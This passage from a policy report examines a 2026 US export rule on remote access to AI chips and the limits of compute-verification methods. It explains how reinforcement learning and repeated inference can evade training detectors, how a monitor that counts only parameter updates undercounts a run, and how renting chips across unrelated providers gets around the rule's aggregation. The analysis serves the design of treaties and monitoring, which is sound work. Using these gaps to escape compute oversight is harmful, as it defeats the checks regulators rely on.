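A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre sends the same signed reply whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model for a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. Enforcing a rule about who may use chips, or for what, therefore requires other evidence.

The US government announced a rule on remote use of advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, says it aims to keep those companies from training advanced models on American chips.

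The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They could reach the European threshold of 10^25 in a little over a year, and the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in 38 days. The rule therefore obstructs frontier training from scratch much more than smaller runs or fine-tuning.

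A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting from several sites, which is another case of compute structuring. The rule counts linked data centres together, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites connected so that they work as a single pool of computing. That covers a cloud company that divides a customer's work among its own buildings. Whether it covers unrelated providers whose chips the customer coordinates with its own software is less clear, and none of those providers would know the customer's total use.

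The rule relies on paperwork to show who is using the chips. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter is treated as knowing that the use is prohibited. Holland & Knight say the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. A data centre would find it much harder to discover whom a model is for than to look up who owns a customer.

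Some parts of the rule depend on what the chips are computing. It exempts recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, if the computing serves no other purpose. A company claiming the exemption must submit a report. A detector that recognised training would do little to help check this report, because companies train recommender systems too. The verifier would need to know which kind of model was being trained.

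The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service that export controls didn't cover, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, a separate measure that Congress is attaching to the defence bill, also restricts remote access. Data centres that already served the listed companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

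### Training that is mostly inference

Developers increasingly improve language models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is trained on its own attempts. Each cycle has four stages.

1. The model writes several answers to each of many problems.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The chips run the answers through the model again and change its parameters, so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the best ones.
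4. The chips that write answers receive the new parameters, and the cycle repeats.

Only the third stage updates the parameters. The first is ordinary inference, and it can take up most of the computing. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model writes k tokens for each one it trains on, the share of operations that go into writing is

2k ÷ (2k + 6).

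If the developer trains on every token once, writing accounts for 25% of the operations. If it writes four tokens for each one it uses, the share is 57%. The share of chip time is larger, because chips that write text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Suppose they perform operations at an eighth of the speed they reach in training. Writing then takes 73% of the chip time in the first case and 91% in the second. (The speeds are invented, but the direction is not in doubt.)

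The share of training that takes this form varies widely between models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the further training that produced R1, most of it reinforcement learning, took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the model it started from. In July of that year, xAI said it had used reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the same scale as the model's original training.

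None of the detection studies described earlier appears to report a detection rate for reinforcement learning. Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's training traces contained a complete parameter update, but in reinforcement learning many minutes might pass between updates. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker for power meters searches only for cycles of a few seconds or less, so it might detect the stage that updates the parameters but would not detect the longer cycle from one update to the next.

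In the most relevant test, Kimpson's, the current probe caught every episode of training on a chip that alternated between training and inference. That suggests a verifier could detect reinforcement learning on a chip that did both jobs. But developers often give the jobs to different chips. In the 91% case above, about 2,600 of 30,000 chips would update the parameters. The other 27,400 would only write answers, so even a perfect monitor would report that they were doing inference.

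Checking records has a similar weakness. In reinforcement learning the chips do generate answers, so re-running the work would confirm them. The verifier would also have to find out where the questions came from and what the operator did with the answers.

Limits on the links between chips may also work less well. Chips that generate practice answers need to send out only text, which the limits that Scher and Thiergart describe would let through. The chips also need to receive new parameters from time to time. To block these updates, inspectors would have to restrict incoming data as strictly as outgoing data, then make exceptions when an operator wanted to install a new model for its customers.

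A compute threshold has to specify whether it counts the computation for writing practice answers during reinforcement learning. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act counts synthetic data generation as part of a model's training computation, which suggests that practice answers count too. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations, the European threshold, on reinforcement learning, and the model writes four tokens for each one it trains on. Only 4.3 × 10^24 of those operations go into updating the parameters. A verifier that measured updates perfectly but treated everything else as inference would put the run at less than half the threshold.

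### Better results without any training

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it do more inference. The model can write out longer reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts and the developer has a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

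1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The developer has used 20 times as much inference without changing any parameters, so there is no training to detect. The extra inference helps less when correct answers are hard to recognise or when the model fails on the same problems every time.

This matters most for a treaty that bans large training runs because of what the resulting models could do. The ban would still limit how capable a model is in a single attempt, but someone with many chips could get more out of a permitted model than the treaty's designers expected. Scher and Thiergart foresaw in 2024 that agreements might eventually have to cover inference and further training after a model's original training run.

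One response is to limit all computing. Inspectors could enforce such a limit by counting chips and hours, without having to distinguish training from inference. But a limit low enough to prevent dangerous uses could also shut down ordinary AI services.

Another option is to monitor what people use models for. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre, and closely monitoring that data centre. This would fail if anyone had already copied the model, and it can't apply to models whose developers have published the parameters. The audit facility in Cankaya's design could check samples of a model's use, but the parties would first have to agree on which uses to forbid.
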